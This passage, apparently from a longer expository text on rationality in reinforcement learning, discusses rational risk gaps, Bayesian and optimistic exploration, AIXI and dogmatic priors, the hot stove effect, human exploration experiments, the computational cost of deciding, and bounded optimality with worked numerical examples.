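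loss(s, a) = Q†(s, a°) − Q†(s, a)

Here Q† is the expected return in deployment from taking an action in state s and acting optimally afterwards, and a° is the perfectly rational action. The expected rational value risk is the sum of the expected losses over every step of an episode, in the states the agent's own policy leads to.

When the unknown arm is bad, pulling the safe arm first has a value of 5 and pulling the unknown arm first has a value of 4.5, so trying the unknown arm loses 0.5. When the unknown arm is good, an agent that plays safe loses 0.5 on each of ten pulls, or 5 in total. In both cases, the total loss equals the optimal policy's return minus the agent's. This holds in general because the values of the intermediate states cancel in the sum.

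Qian and colleagues describe their view of rationality as "local and immediate", and say that a rational agent need not anticipate the future. They do score one action at a time, but Q† includes all later reward, so an agent scores well only if its actions are good when later reward is counted, whether or not it foresees that reward.

Averaged over the agent's beliefs, always playing safe loses a total of 0.4 × 5 = 2, and the trial loses 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The objective measure then ranks the two policies in the same order as the evidence-relative standard. The standards disagree only when judging a single case in which the judge knows which arm the agent faced and the agent does not.

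### The rational risk gap

A designer usually cannot compute the risk in deployment because the deployment environment is unknown. Qian and colleagues therefore define a counterpart for training, which is the average loss over the training episodes, measured by the training environment's true values. They call the absolute difference between the two risks the rational risk gap and divide it into two parts.

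The extrinsic gap comes from differences between the environments. For episodes of H steps, it is at most

L·H·W(start) + H²·L·(M + 1)·W(transitions)

W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. The first W compares the starting states in training and deployment, and the second compares the transition probabilities. L limits how sharply values differ between neighbouring states, and M limits how fast changed transitions lead the agent into different states. Because the second term grows with the square of H, a small error in a simulator matters much more in long tasks.

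The intrinsic gap arises because the agent learns from a limited sample of states, and the sample changes as its policy changes. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

K·H·√(2 log|A|) + 2C + 3H²·√(log(4H/δ) / 2T)

where |A| is the number of actions, T is the number of training episodes, and K limits how much a change of policy affects the average value of the states the agent visits. C is the Rademacher complexity of the possible value functions, added up over the steps. It measures how closely they could fit random noise.

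Only the last term contains T explicitly, and halving it takes four times as many episodes. As T grows without limit, the terms for the environment, the policy and the complexity remain in the bound. The environment term remains because more practice in a wrong simulator does not correct the simulator. The other two terms are weaker evidence of lasting irrationality. The policy term comes from comparing the final policy with every earlier one, starting from random choice, and the complexity often shrinks with more data if the value functions are simple enough. An upper bound that stays above zero also does not prove that the gap itself stays above zero.

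### Tests on Taxi and Cliff Walking

Qian and colleagues tested the theory with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table of values. In Taxi, a simulated world with 500 states, the agent picks up a passenger and drives to one of four landmarks. In Cliff Walking, it crosses a 48-square grid beside a cliff, and falling gives a reward of −100. Both worlds are small enough for the researchers to calculate the true values exactly.

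During training, but not in deployment, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one 10 per cent of the time. The agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They expected the gap to shrink with ℓ2 regularisation, which limits the network's complexity by penalising large weights.

| ℓ2 penalty | Taxi: gap | Taxi: mean reward | Cliff Walking: gap | Cliff Walking: mean reward |
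|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.34 ± 22.91 | −42.84 | 206.67 ± 26.50 | −96.34 |
| 10⁻³ | 15.07 ± 5.71 | −16.16 | 150.13 ± 18.08 | −43.24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 17.24 ± 5.66 | −18.08 | 204.48 ± 24.52 | −41.86 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 26.95 ± 25.04 | −13.54 | 167.81 ± 12.83 | −41.74 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 19.31 ± 6.79 | −15.02 | 206.66 ± 46.32 | −41.84 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 16.16 ± 5.55 | −22.18 | 162.72 ± 16.84 | −41.18 |

The strongest penalty gave the smallest gap in both worlds, but the gap did not shrink steadily as the penalty increased. In Taxi the weakest penalty did almost as well as the strongest, and in Cliff Walking a penalty of 10⁻⁶ did not change the gap. If the spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the improvement from the strongest penalty is about 3.9 times its standard error in Cliff Walking but only 1.9 times in Taxi, where chance is a more plausible explanation.

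Qian and colleagues also report smaller gaps with other forms of regularisation and with domain randomisation, which varies the environment during training. The gap grew as they raised the rate of random actions in training from 0 to 70 per cent. They conclude that the experiments fully agree with the theory, but the agreement is only on the direction of the effects, because the bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1 and the test environments use much larger penalties.

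The gap also does not reliably indicate how well an agent acts. In Cliff Walking, a penalty of 10⁻⁴ left the gap almost unchanged but more than halved the agent's losses, from −96.34 to −41.86. In a variant of the experiment, the gap was small early in training because the agents fell off the cliff so soon that little loss could accumulate. An agent that performs equally badly in training and deployment has a small gap, so judging its rationality also requires measuring the risk itself.

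### Should the standard be objective?

The random actions in Cliff Walking make the objective standard harder to accept. The shortest route follows the edge of the drop for ten squares. In training, a random action moves the agent over the edge with a probability of 0.1 × ¼ = 2.5 per cent at each of those squares, or about 22 per cent over the whole route. A route one row further from the edge takes only two more steps, so the agent is right to learn it in training. In deployment the agent takes no random actions, so the detour is a failure of rationality by Qian and colleagues' definition, even though the agent could not have known from its observations that the danger was gone.

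Qian and colleagues know that other accounts judge agents by their beliefs, and they give two reasons for judging behaviour instead. The first is that training is so opaque and uses so much data that examining what an agent is capable of may be intractable. The second is that a measure of behaviour bears more directly on how an agent affects people. These are good reasons to measure behaviour, since a car crash harms the passenger even if the software was acting on misleading evidence. But they do not explain why a shortfall caused by ignorance should count as irrationality.

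The paper also defines rationality inconsistently. In the introduction, an action is rational if it is optimal "given all information available at that time". This definition depends on the agent's evidence, but the formal definition uses true values that the agent may have no way to learn. The argument from intractability applies to the objective standard too. The researchers could compute the true values only because the test worlds were tiny. For larger problems, they propose using the algorithm's own estimates instead, which adds as much as twice the estimation error to the bound at every step.

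They also use "bounded rationality" for any departure from perfectly rational action, whereas Simon meant a standard that limited agents could meet.

### Planning over beliefs

The evidence-relative standard can also be stated exactly. A Bayesian agent begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each environment it might be in, and revises these probabilities as evidence arrives. It can then choose the Bayes-optimal policy, the one with the highest expected return over all those environments.

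In the ten-pull example, let n be the number of pulls left and p the probability that the untried arm is good. The value of the situation is

V(n, p) = max of 0.5 + V(n − 1, p) and p·n + (1 − p) × 0.5 × (n − 1)

The agent can play safe for now, or it can try the unknown arm and then keep whichever arm is better. With ten pulls left, trying the unknown arm gives up 0.1 on average at the first pull, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. In return, there is a 40 per cent chance of earning an extra 0.5 at each of the nine later pulls, which adds 1.8 on average. The net gain is 1.7, the difference between an expected total of 6.7 from trying the unknown arm and 5 from playing safe on all ten pulls.

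This information becomes less valuable as fewer pulls remain. With two pulls left, the trial is worth 1.1 and playing safe is worth 1, but with one pull left, the trial is worth 0.4 and playing safe is worth 0.5. The rational choice changes even though the agent's belief about the arm is the same. With ten pulls left, the trial is the better choice whenever p is above 1/11.

The equation is a Bellman equation in which the state includes the agent's belief. A Bayes-optimal policy is therefore an optimal policy for a larger problem that includes the agent's uncertainty. Exploration needs no separate justification, because the agent explores exactly as much as the information is worth. However, the number of possible beliefs usually grows too fast for anyone to compute the policy exactly.

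The British statistician John Gittins found an important exception in the 1970s. It applies when there are several independent arms and the agent pulls one at a time, discounting future reward at a constant rate forever. Each arm has a number, now called the Gittins index, that depends on that arm alone, and the optimal policy is always to pull the arm with the highest index. The index is the guaranteed payment per step that would leave the agent indifferent between taking it forever and trying the arm with the option of switching to the payment later.

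For the unknown arm in the example, the index g satisfies

g = p + (1 − p)·γ·g, so g = p / (1 − (1 − p)·γ)

With p = 0.4 and γ = 0.9, the index is 0.4/0.46, or about 0.87. The agent should therefore try this arm before any safe arm that pays less than 0.87, even though its expected payment is 0.4. If γ is below 1/3, the index is below 0.5, and the agent never leaves a safe arm that pays 0.5. If another arm pays 1 on each pull with a fixed but unknown probability, and all probabilities are equally likely at first, its expected payment is 0.5 and its index with γ = 0.9 is about 0.70. The method works only if an arm stays the same while the agent pulls others, so it fails in most problems where actions change the agent's situation.

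Even perfect Bayesian exploration may end in a lasting mistake. In 1974 the economist Michael Rothschild analysed a shop that experiments with two prices without knowing how customers will respond. A shop that experiments optimally may still settle on the worse price forever, because after a run of bad luck with the better price, it expects to gain less from another test than the test would cost. The shop's choices are all rational by the evidence-relative standard, even though charging the worse price is a mistake by the objective standard.

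### Axioms for an agent with beliefs

Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given and use axioms to derive utilities from preferences. In *Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) instead take rewards as given and ask when an agent's choices imply that it assigns probabilities.

In their simplest setting, the agent accepts or rejects contracts, which list a gain or loss for each possible event. They require four things:

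1. The agent has a verdict on every contract, which may be that either decision is fine.
2. It accepts a contract exactly when it would reject the reverse of that contract.
3. If it accepts two contracts, it also accepts their sum and any positive multiple of them.
4. It accepts any contract that cannot lose and never accepts one that is certain to lose.

Suppose an agent accepts two contracts. The first gains 1 if the unknown arm is good and loses 2 if it is bad, and the second loses 2 if the arm is good and gains 1 if it is bad. By the third axiom the agent must also accept the two together, but the fourth rules this out because the combination loses 1 in either case. Sunehag and Hutter prove that an agent satisfying all four axioms behaves as if it had a unique probability for each event, accepting contracts with a positive expected value and rejecting those with a negative one. For example,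 an agent that gives the unknown arm a 0.4 chance of being good is indifferent between accepting and rejecting a contract that gains 0.6 if the arm is good and loses 0.4 if it is bad.

Sunehag and Hutter extend the result to sequences of actions by treating a whole policy as one choice. The agent need not store any probabilities, since the theorem concerns only its decisions. But it must be able to judge every possible contract, which is a strong form of completeness. They acknowledge that an agent with a single task may manage without probabilities. Someone choosing between two equally good and expensive pizza companies needs to know only which is more likely to deliver on time. A reinforcement learner trained on one reward function is in a similar position, so the theorem gives little reason to expect it to have a full set of beliefs.

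Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, apply the axioms to agents that explore. The strictest version requires a Bayesian agent. Qian and colleagues object that this excludes ε-greedy exploration, a common method in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability at every step. If an agent in the ten-pull example has tried the unknown arm and then picks an arm at random 10 per cent of the time, it loses another 9 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.225 on average, even though it has nothing left to learn. *Exploration Potential* (2016) calls the method a poor exploration strategy, although the leading deep reinforcement learning systems of the time relied on it. The method is hard to defend as the choice of an agent that could plan, but a designer may still prefer it because it takes little computation and keeps the agent from overlooking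 an action entirely.

Sunehag and Hutter also call it irrational to explore an option simply because it is uncertain. If one option returns between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8, the first is not worth investigating, because its best result is below the second's worst. An algorithm that always chooses the most uncertain option would still pick the first.

### The case for optimism

A third option might return anything between 0.2 and 0.85. If all values in each range are equally likely, its average return is 0.525, compared with 0.75 for the option that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximises only the expected return of its next choice would never try the third option. Sunehag and Hutter loosen their axioms to let an agent choose it because it might be the best.

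The argument for optimism is that real agents cannot plan over their whole lives. An agent that will play a thousand games of Pac-Man may be able to plan only one game ahead. If it maximises its expected score in each game, it treats each game as its last and may never learn a better strategy. Optimism compensates for the short plan by giving the agent a reason to try options that could turn out well.

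Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, give a simple algorithm for a finite set of possible environments without chance events:

1. Among the environments that fit the evidence so far, pick the one in which the agent could earn the most.
2. Follow the optimal policy for that environment until an observation contradicts it.
3. Discard every environment that the evidence contradicts, and return to the first step.

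If the set includes the true environment, the agent eventually acts optimally given its history. Contradictions can happen only finitely often, because each removes at least one environment. After the last contradiction, the agent receives the reward its chosen environment predicts. This is at least as much as it could get in the true environment, because otherwise it would have chosen the true one.

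Sunehag and Hutter also give an upper bound on the number of steps at which the agent's prospects are more than ε below the best available. With N environments, the bound is N × log(ε(1 − γ)) / (γ − 1). For two environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is about 92 steps. The bound can be very loose. If the ten-pull example continued forever, the agent would have at most one such step.

Optimism can lower an agent's expected reward. An optimistic agent with ten pulls tries the unknown arm even if the chance that it is good is 1 per cent, which reduces its expected total from 5 to about 4.56. The danger is greater in environments where mistakes are irreversible. According to the 2015 paper, an agent that destroys itself acts optimally from then on, since nothing it could do would change its reward. In Hutter's example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to the highest reward forever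 and the other to the lowest, and has no clue which is which, so no learning method can guarantee a good result.

A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one environment at random according to its beliefs, acting for a while as if it were the true one, and then drawing again. In the ten-pull example, it tries the unknown arm at the first pull with probability 0.4. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), the expected value of a version of this method approaches the optimal value even in environments that are not Markov. Its average loss per step also shrinks to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes.

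### AIXI and the choice of prior

A Bayesian agent needs a prior before it has any evidence. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, has a prior that covers every environment a computer program could produce. AIXI is not computable, but *AIXIjs*, an online demonstration, describes such models as attempts to define what rational behaviour would be under minimal assumptions if computation were no obstacle.

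AIXI halves an environment's weight for every additional bit in the shortest program that generates it, so an environment whose program is ten bits shorter than another's gets about a thousand times the weight. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive this kind of agent from four principles: its predictions come from a program, its choices are consistent, it is initially indifferent between programs of equal length, and it does not change its plans when an observation confirms what it expected.

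The length of a program depends on the universal Turing machine that runs it. The choice of machine matters little for predicting a sequence, because changing it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

Their main example is the dogmatic prior. They take any policy a computer could carry out and construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. They then choose a machine that gives this environment enough weight to deter the agent from departing. While the agent follows the policy, its observations fit the normal and constructed environments equally well, so they never reduce the weight of the constructed environment relative to the normal one.

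Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one arm gives a reward of 0.1 while another gives 1. If the normal environments have a combined weight of about 4.8 per cent, the agent values a switch at no more than 0.048, less than the 0.1 it already receives, so it stays with the first arm forever. In another of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly but gets only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Like the Q-learner that kept choosing action A, AIXI learns the true value of its own behaviour but not the value of the actions it never takes.

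Leike and Hutter go through the other standards that might rescue AIXI's claim to optimality and find a difficulty with each.

| Standard | What it requires | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality in the true environment | The highest expected return there | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | No other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere | Every policy meets it |
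| Highest average over a universal prior | The best average score, with simpler environments counting for more | The ranking depends on the choice of machine |
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The shortfall from the best value disappears over time | No agent achieves it in all computable environments |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average shortfall disappears over time | It demands dangerous exploration, and an agent stuck in a trap may qualify |

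Leike and Hutter agree with the obvious defence of AIXI, that the dogmatic prior is unnatural, but nobody has found an accepted definition of a natural machine. One attempt looked for machines that other machines can easily simulate, but this problem has no solution. Some agents avoid the problem of dogmatic priors. An agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by later punishment. In Markov decision processes where every state remains reachable, a Bayesian agent that becomes steadily more patient learns to act optimally.

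An agent with a dogmatic prior satisfies Sunehag and Hutter's strict axioms, although most people would call its fear unfounded. The evidence-relative standard therefore has to restrict which priors are reasonable as well as require consistency, and a Bayesian calculation does not supply that restriction. The objective standard avoids this dispute because the loss it identifies does not depend on what the agent should have believed. It is therefore useful for finding agents that have stopped learning too soon, even if it is too severe as a standard of rationality.

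### The hot stove effect

Agents much simpler than AIXI also fail to learn about options they avoid. Jerker Denrell and James March named this the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March simulated learners that repeat what has gone well and avoid what has gone badly. These learners drifted towards safe and familiar options, even when a risky alternative was just as good on average.

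In a simple example, one arm always pays 0.5, and another pays 1 or 0 with equal probability. Each learner starts with the risky arm and gives it up for good once its average payment falls below 0.5. Half the learners leave after the first pull. Only 25 per cent remain after ten pulls and 8 per cent after 100, although the two arms are equally good. A learner that underestimates the risky arm stops collecting the evidence that would correct its estimate, while one that overestimates it keeps pulling and discovers the error. If the risky arm paid 1 with a probability of 0.6, it would be the better arm, but two thirds of the learners would still abandon it eventually.

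These learners might appear to dislike risk even though they have no preference about it. In *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* (2007), Denrell proved that this bias can remain even when the learner follows an optimal exploration policy. He also found that learners take more risks if they can see what the rejected option would have yielded.

Yael Niv, Daphna Joel and colleagues applied a similar explanation to bees in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments* (2002). In experiments by the biologist Leslie Real, bumblebees chose between flowers that always held 2 microlitres of nectar and flowers that held 6 microlitres a third of the time and were otherwise empty. Both kinds averaged 2 microlitres, but the bees made about 85 per cent of their visits to the constant flowers. Economists would usually attribute this preference to a utility function in which each additional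 drop is worth less than the one before.

Niv and colleagues simulated bees with small neural networks that learned which colour of flower to visit. An evolutionary algorithm selected the learning rules that gathered the most nectar in a field where the better colour could change during a bee's life. The evolved bees adapted quickly and avoided variable flowers, although their reward was only the amount of nectar. They avoided variable flowers even when their ancestors had evolved in fields without them.

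The cause is fast learning, which gives the latest visit a great deal of weight. In the extreme case, a bee remembers only the last amount it found in each kind of flower. Suppose it visits the kind with the higher remembered amount 90 per cent of the time and the other kind 10 per cent of the time. It then rarely returns to variable flowers after finding one empty. With Real's quantities, this bee would make 86 per cent of its visits to constant flowers. The close match with real bees means little, since the figure falls to 73 per cent if the bee explores 20 per cent of the time. But the calculation does show that learning alone can produce a strong apparent aversion to risk. Fast learning is useful where flowers change, so the bias may be a side effect of a good learning rule.

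### How people explore

Under the evidence-relative standard, people should explore more when they have more choices left to make. It is hard to test whether they do when they choose freely, because they pick the options they like more often, so the less familiar option is usually also the one that has given lower rewards. Robert Wilson, Andra Geana and colleagues solved this problem with the horizon task in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma* (2014).

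Participants played many short games with two slot machines. In each game, one machine gave an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other's average differed by 4 to 30 points. Rewards varied around these averages with a standard deviation of 8. The experimenters dictated the first four choices. In some games participants played each machine twice, and in others they played one machine once and the other three times. They then had either one free choice or six.

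Participants have the same amount of evidence at the first free choice whether it is their only one or the first of six, so the two conditions can be compared directly. The standard error in the estimate of a machine's average is 8 points after one payment and 4.6 points after three. This difference should not matter to someone who has one choice left and only wants the higher expected payment, but when six choices are left, trying the less familiar machine may improve the next five.

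Participants chose the less familiar machine more often when they had six choices to make than when they had one, even after accounting for the payments they had seen. Wilson and colleagues call this directed exploration. A Bayesian planner would make the same change, but under the objective standard it would be an error whenever the less familiar machine was worse.

The participants also chose more randomly when they had six choices left. They more often picked the machine with the lower observed average, even when they had seen both machines equally often. A Bayesian planner doesn't need to choose randomly, since at least one option is always best given its beliefs. Random choice can still produce useful information without a plan, as in Thompson sampling or softmax choice, where an agent is more likely to pick options that look better. The randomness increased when information was more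 useful, so carelessness is not a good explanation for it.

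## The cost of computing what to do

A person can work out the Bayes-optimal policy by hand for two levers and ten pulls, but in larger problems even the fastest computer cannot. The definition of an optimal policy does not account for the time and effort needed to find one.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

Dynamic programming has to visit every state, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. A control panel with 10 on-off switches has 1,024 states, and one with 50 has about 10¹⁵. Psychologists who study planning often use a version of four-in-a-row played on a four-by-nine board, which has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*. A computer that evaluated a million positions a second would need about 380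 years to go through them once.

Planning is harder still when part of the state is hidden. An agent that receives one of two observations at each step could have seen any of about a million sequences after 20 steps, and a complete plan must specify an action for each. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning a fixed number of steps ahead in a partially observable MDP is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. Omid Madani and colleagues later showed that without a limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can determine in every case whether some plan reaches a given expected return.

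Even a single choice from a short list of actions can be intractable. Liu (2026), in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing*, considers an agent that acts once, after seeing a signal, and knows exactly how the signal is produced. For example, an investor may know how a firm keeps its accounts and how its auditors work, but she still has to calculate how likely the published figures would be if the firm were sound and if it were failing. Liu proves that no efficient algorithm chooses correctly after every signal from every such process, unless one action is best in every state, in which case the agent can ignore the signal. The proof assumes P ≠ PP, a weaker conjecture than P ≠ NP, and holds even when there are only two possible signals.

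It can be hard to guarantee even a nearly optimal choice. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 10 in rain and 8 in sunshine, and leaving it at home is worth 2 in rain and 10 in sunshine. Someone who always carries the umbrella gets at least 80 per cent of the best available payoff without looking at a forecast. Liu proves that if P ≠ NP, no efficient deterministic algorithm can guarantee more than 80 per cent after every signal from every process. This is a worst-case result, however, and most weather forecasts are easy to interpret. Liu also shows that when the number of possible signals is small enough and an agent needs only to do well on average, it can get close to the best payoff by simulating the process many times and counting the results.

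### A bet on a digit of pi

The statistician Leonard Savage, who derived probabilities and utilities from axioms about preference, noticed that his theory ignored the effort of thinking. A person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation costs more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the problem in 1967.

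Suppose a £2 ticket pays £10 if some very distant digit is a 7. Arithmetic determines the digit, so the theory allows only a probability of 1 or 0. A sensible person who has not computed it would put the probability of a 7 at one in ten, value the ticket at £1 and decline to buy. If she computed the digit first, she would have a one in ten chance of finding a 7 and making a profit of £8. The computation is therefore worth 80 pence to her, and she should not do it if it costs more.

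Her reasoning is hard to fault, but it treats a fact of arithmetic as uncertain. Standard probability theory requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows logically from what it knows, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Hacking points out that the difficulty is general. By this standard, anyone who has learned the rules of chess ought already to know who wins with perfect play, because the answer follows from the rules. The evidence-relative standard therefore makes allowance for facts an agent has not observed, but not for conclusions it has yet to work out from what it knows.

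Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the time and effort that thinking takes, or whether that would lead to paradox. It is hard to decide how much logic an agent may overlook. An agent whose probabilities must respect every logical relation is omniscient again, but without any such requirement, no set of beliefs would be inconsistent. The person with the ticket can treat all ten digits as equally likely, but she should presumably still notice that the digit cannot be both 7 and 8.

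### What a computation is worth

One practical approach is to evaluate a computation like any other way of getting information. Suppose an agent knows that one move is worth 10. Another move is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, and the agent can find out which by thinking. Without thinking, it should take the known move, since the other is worth only 9 on average. If it thinks first, half the time it will find that the other move is worth 14 and switch, and otherwise it will keep the 10, for an average of ½ × 14 + ½ × 10 = 12. Thinking gains 2, so it is worthwhile only if the resources it uses are worth less than 2.

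All of the gain comes from the chance that the agent will switch moves. If the other move were worth either 4 or 9, the agent would gain nothing by finding out which, because it would take the known move anyway.

An agent that considers one computation at a time can stop too early. Suppose one move is known to be worth 10, and the other is worth 4 plus two unknown amounts, each equally likely to be 0 or 4. Working out either amount reduces the agent's payoff by 0.1. The second move is worth 8 on average, and working out one amount can raise that estimate to 10 at most. That only equals the known move, so one computation alone gains nothing. Working out both amounts reveals a move worth 12 a quarter of the time, for an average gain of 0.5 before the reductions. If the agent works out the second amount only when the first is 4, the reductions average 0.15, leaving a net gain of 0.35.

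Deciding what to think about is therefore a sequential decision problem of its own. Its states are the agent's beliefs b, and its actions are the available computations together with the option to stop and act. If each computation costs c and changes the beliefs to b′, the value of having beliefs b is

V(b) = max of u(b) and −c + E V(b′)

where u(b) is the expected value of the move that currently looks best, and the second term uses the most valuable computation available. This is the Bellman equation applied to thinking, and researchers call the approach rational metareasoning. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the idea to memory, with a formal model in which the agent's choices also determine what it will remember.

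### Four notions of rationality

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) compares four standards for an agent that has to think before it acts. The differences are easy to see in tournament chess, where a player whose clock runs out loses the game.

A perfectly rational player makes the best move at every instant, given what it has observed. It may not know its opponent's plans, but it has to choose its move without delay. No computer can do this in a game as complex as chess.

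A program is calculatively rational if it eventually returns the move that was best when it started computing. A program that searches every line to the end of the game meets this standard, but Russell and Subramanian estimate that it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, so it would lose on time before it moved. They complain that much of the theory of artificial intelligence had aimed at calculative rationality, which left engineers building working programs to rely on trial and error.

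Metalevel rationality requires an agent to choose its computations rationally, as well as its moves. In 1971 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a version called type II rationality, which means maximising expected utility with the cost of deliberation included. In a game with a time limit for each move, a type II rational player examines the series of positions that leads it to the best choice, among all the series it could finish in time. But to pick that series, it would have to know which positions are worth examining before it examines them. Good suggested a fairly simple rule for choosing what to examine, which Russell and Subramanian regard as nearly practical but far from optimal.

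Bounded optimality is a proposed standard of rationality that applies to an agent's whole program. A chess program is bounded-optimal if no other program that the same computer can run would score better on average against the same opponents under the same time limits.

### Deciding how long to decide

Metalevel rationality leads to an infinite regress. *On Agent-Based Modeling of Complex Systems* (Das, 2006) describes this regress using notation from the economist John Conlisk. Let P be a decision problem and F(P) the larger problem of solving P while accounting for the cost of deliberation. Solving F(P) also takes deliberation, so the agent ought to solve F(F(P)) instead, then F(F(F(P))), and so on. Das notes that researchers almost always stop at F(P) and assume it is good enough.

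That assumption is often reasonable, because the stakes tend to shrink from one level to the next. In the example with the known move worth 10, if finding out reduces the reward by 1, the agent gains 1 by thinking and nothing by acting at once. Choosing correctly between thinking and acting is thus worth at most 1, and long deliberation about that choice could easily reduce the reward by more. A simple habit, such as always checking an unfamiliar move once, would do better. Showing that the habit is the best one would restart the regress, but the agent can follow it without doing so.

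Bounded optimality builds on that possibility. Russell and Subramanian define the optimal program as

l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(l, M, E)

where M is the machine, L_M is the set of programs it can run, and V is the expected utility of what happens when the machine runs program l in the environments E. The machine never has to decide how long to decide. It runs its program, which already contains whatever habits of deliberation work best on average. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power of 67 million different programs, and at least one of them must score as well at tournament chess as any of the others. Unlike the perfectly rational player, that program certainly exists, although nobody knows which it is.

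On this view, a program is rational when it does well overall across the situations it will meet, even if some of its individual actions are poor. In a fully solved MDP, an optimal policy has no poor actions, because under the Bellman equation it takes the best action in every state. When computation is limited, the best available policy may choose the wrong action in many states.

Suppose each question in a quiz shows a 600-digit product of two randomly chosen primes and asks for the last digit of the smaller one. Every question has a right answer, so a best action always exists, but no practical method is known for factoring such numbers. Large primes end in 1, 3, 7 and 9 about equally often, so a program that always answers 3 scores about 25 per cent, and no known practical program does appreciably better. A program that always answers 7 does better on the questions where 7 is right, but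 no better over the whole quiz. A programmer could store the correct answers to a few questions, but a machine with limited memory can store only a negligible share of the answers it might need.

Rule utilitarians face a similar problem in ethics. They judge an act by whether it follows the best general rule, and their critics ask why anyone should follow a rule when breaking it would plainly do more good. A defender of bounded optimality has a better answer than most rule utilitarians. If the agent could tell with little computation that its program was about to make a mistake, a program that included this check would score higher, so the original program was not optimal.

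### A mail sorter with a deadline

Russell and Subramanian also built provably bounded-optimal agents for a machine that sorts letters by reading their postcodes. The machine has to finish with one letter before the next arrives. It can run several reading procedures in turn, and when time is up it uses the result of the most accurate one it has completed.

For example, a quick procedure might take 1 second and be right 60 per cent of the time, while a slow one takes 5 seconds and is right 95 per cent of the time. A correct reading is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0.

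| Program | Next letter arrives after exactly 5 seconds | Next letter equally likely at any time from 0 to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Quick procedure | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Slow procedure | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.60 | 0.68 |

If the deadline is certain, the machine should run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If it is uncertain, running the quick procedure first provides an answer in case the slow one does not finish. Russell and Subramanian prove that with a random deadline, an optimal sequence always exists that runs its procedures in order of increasing accuracy. The best program also depends on the hardware. On a machine half as fast, the slow procedure takes 10 seconds and never finishes in time to help, so the program can leave it out.

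In their simulation, the researchers gave the sorter 40 neural networks, with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that accuracy rose with running time, with the 1-second network right 59 per cent of the time and the 5-second network 99 per cent. Letters arrived at random intervals. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both performed best at about six letters a minute, where the sequence achieved about 7 per cent more utility per second on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. Because the researchers assumed the accuracy curve and tested no real letters, the 7 per cent figure illustrates the method but is weak evidence about actual sorting offices.

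A designer who doesn't know when the deadlines will fall can write a program that runs the best procedure for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. Russell and Subramanian show that on a machine four times as fast, this program does at least as well as one designed for the actual deadlines. The first run long enough for the task lasts less than twice as long as necessary, and all the earlier runs together take less time than that one, so the whole sequence takes less than four times as long as necessary.

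### Resource rationality

Psychologists have applied bounded optimality to the brain. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, begin with the mind that would achieve the highest expected utility over a whole lifetime, out of all the minds that a human brain could support. Nobody can calculate this, so they divide life into separate decisions and define the best heuristic for each one:

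h⋆ = argmax over h in H_B of E[u(result)] − E[cost(t_h, ρ, λ)]

H_B is the set of heuristics that brain B can carry out. The cost of a heuristic depends on how long it takes, t_h, on the mental resources it occupies, ρ, and on what those resources would be worth elsewhere, λ. Suppose someone choosing a phone contract can spend a minute accepting the first one advertised, which is worth 20, or half an hour comparing every contract on the market to find one worth 30. If a minute of her attention is worth 0.2, comparing is better, with a net value of 24 against 19.8, but if a minute is worth 0.5, accepting the first contract is better, with 19.5 against 15.

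This formula measures a heuristic by its results in the actual environment, so it is an objective standard. Lieder and Griffiths also give an evidence-relative version, which averages over all the environments that are possible given what a person has learned and what evolution has built into them.

Satisficing, Simon's rule of stopping at the first acceptable option, can be optimal when searching has a cost. Suppose offers for a used car are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and each additional offer costs the seller 2 in time and trouble. If her best offer so far is x, one more will improve on it by (100 − x)²/200 on average. That equals her cost of 2 when x is 80, so she should accept the first offer of 80 or more. If each offer cost 8, she should accept 60. Simon's theory left open what makes an option acceptable, and in this example the cost of searching determines it.

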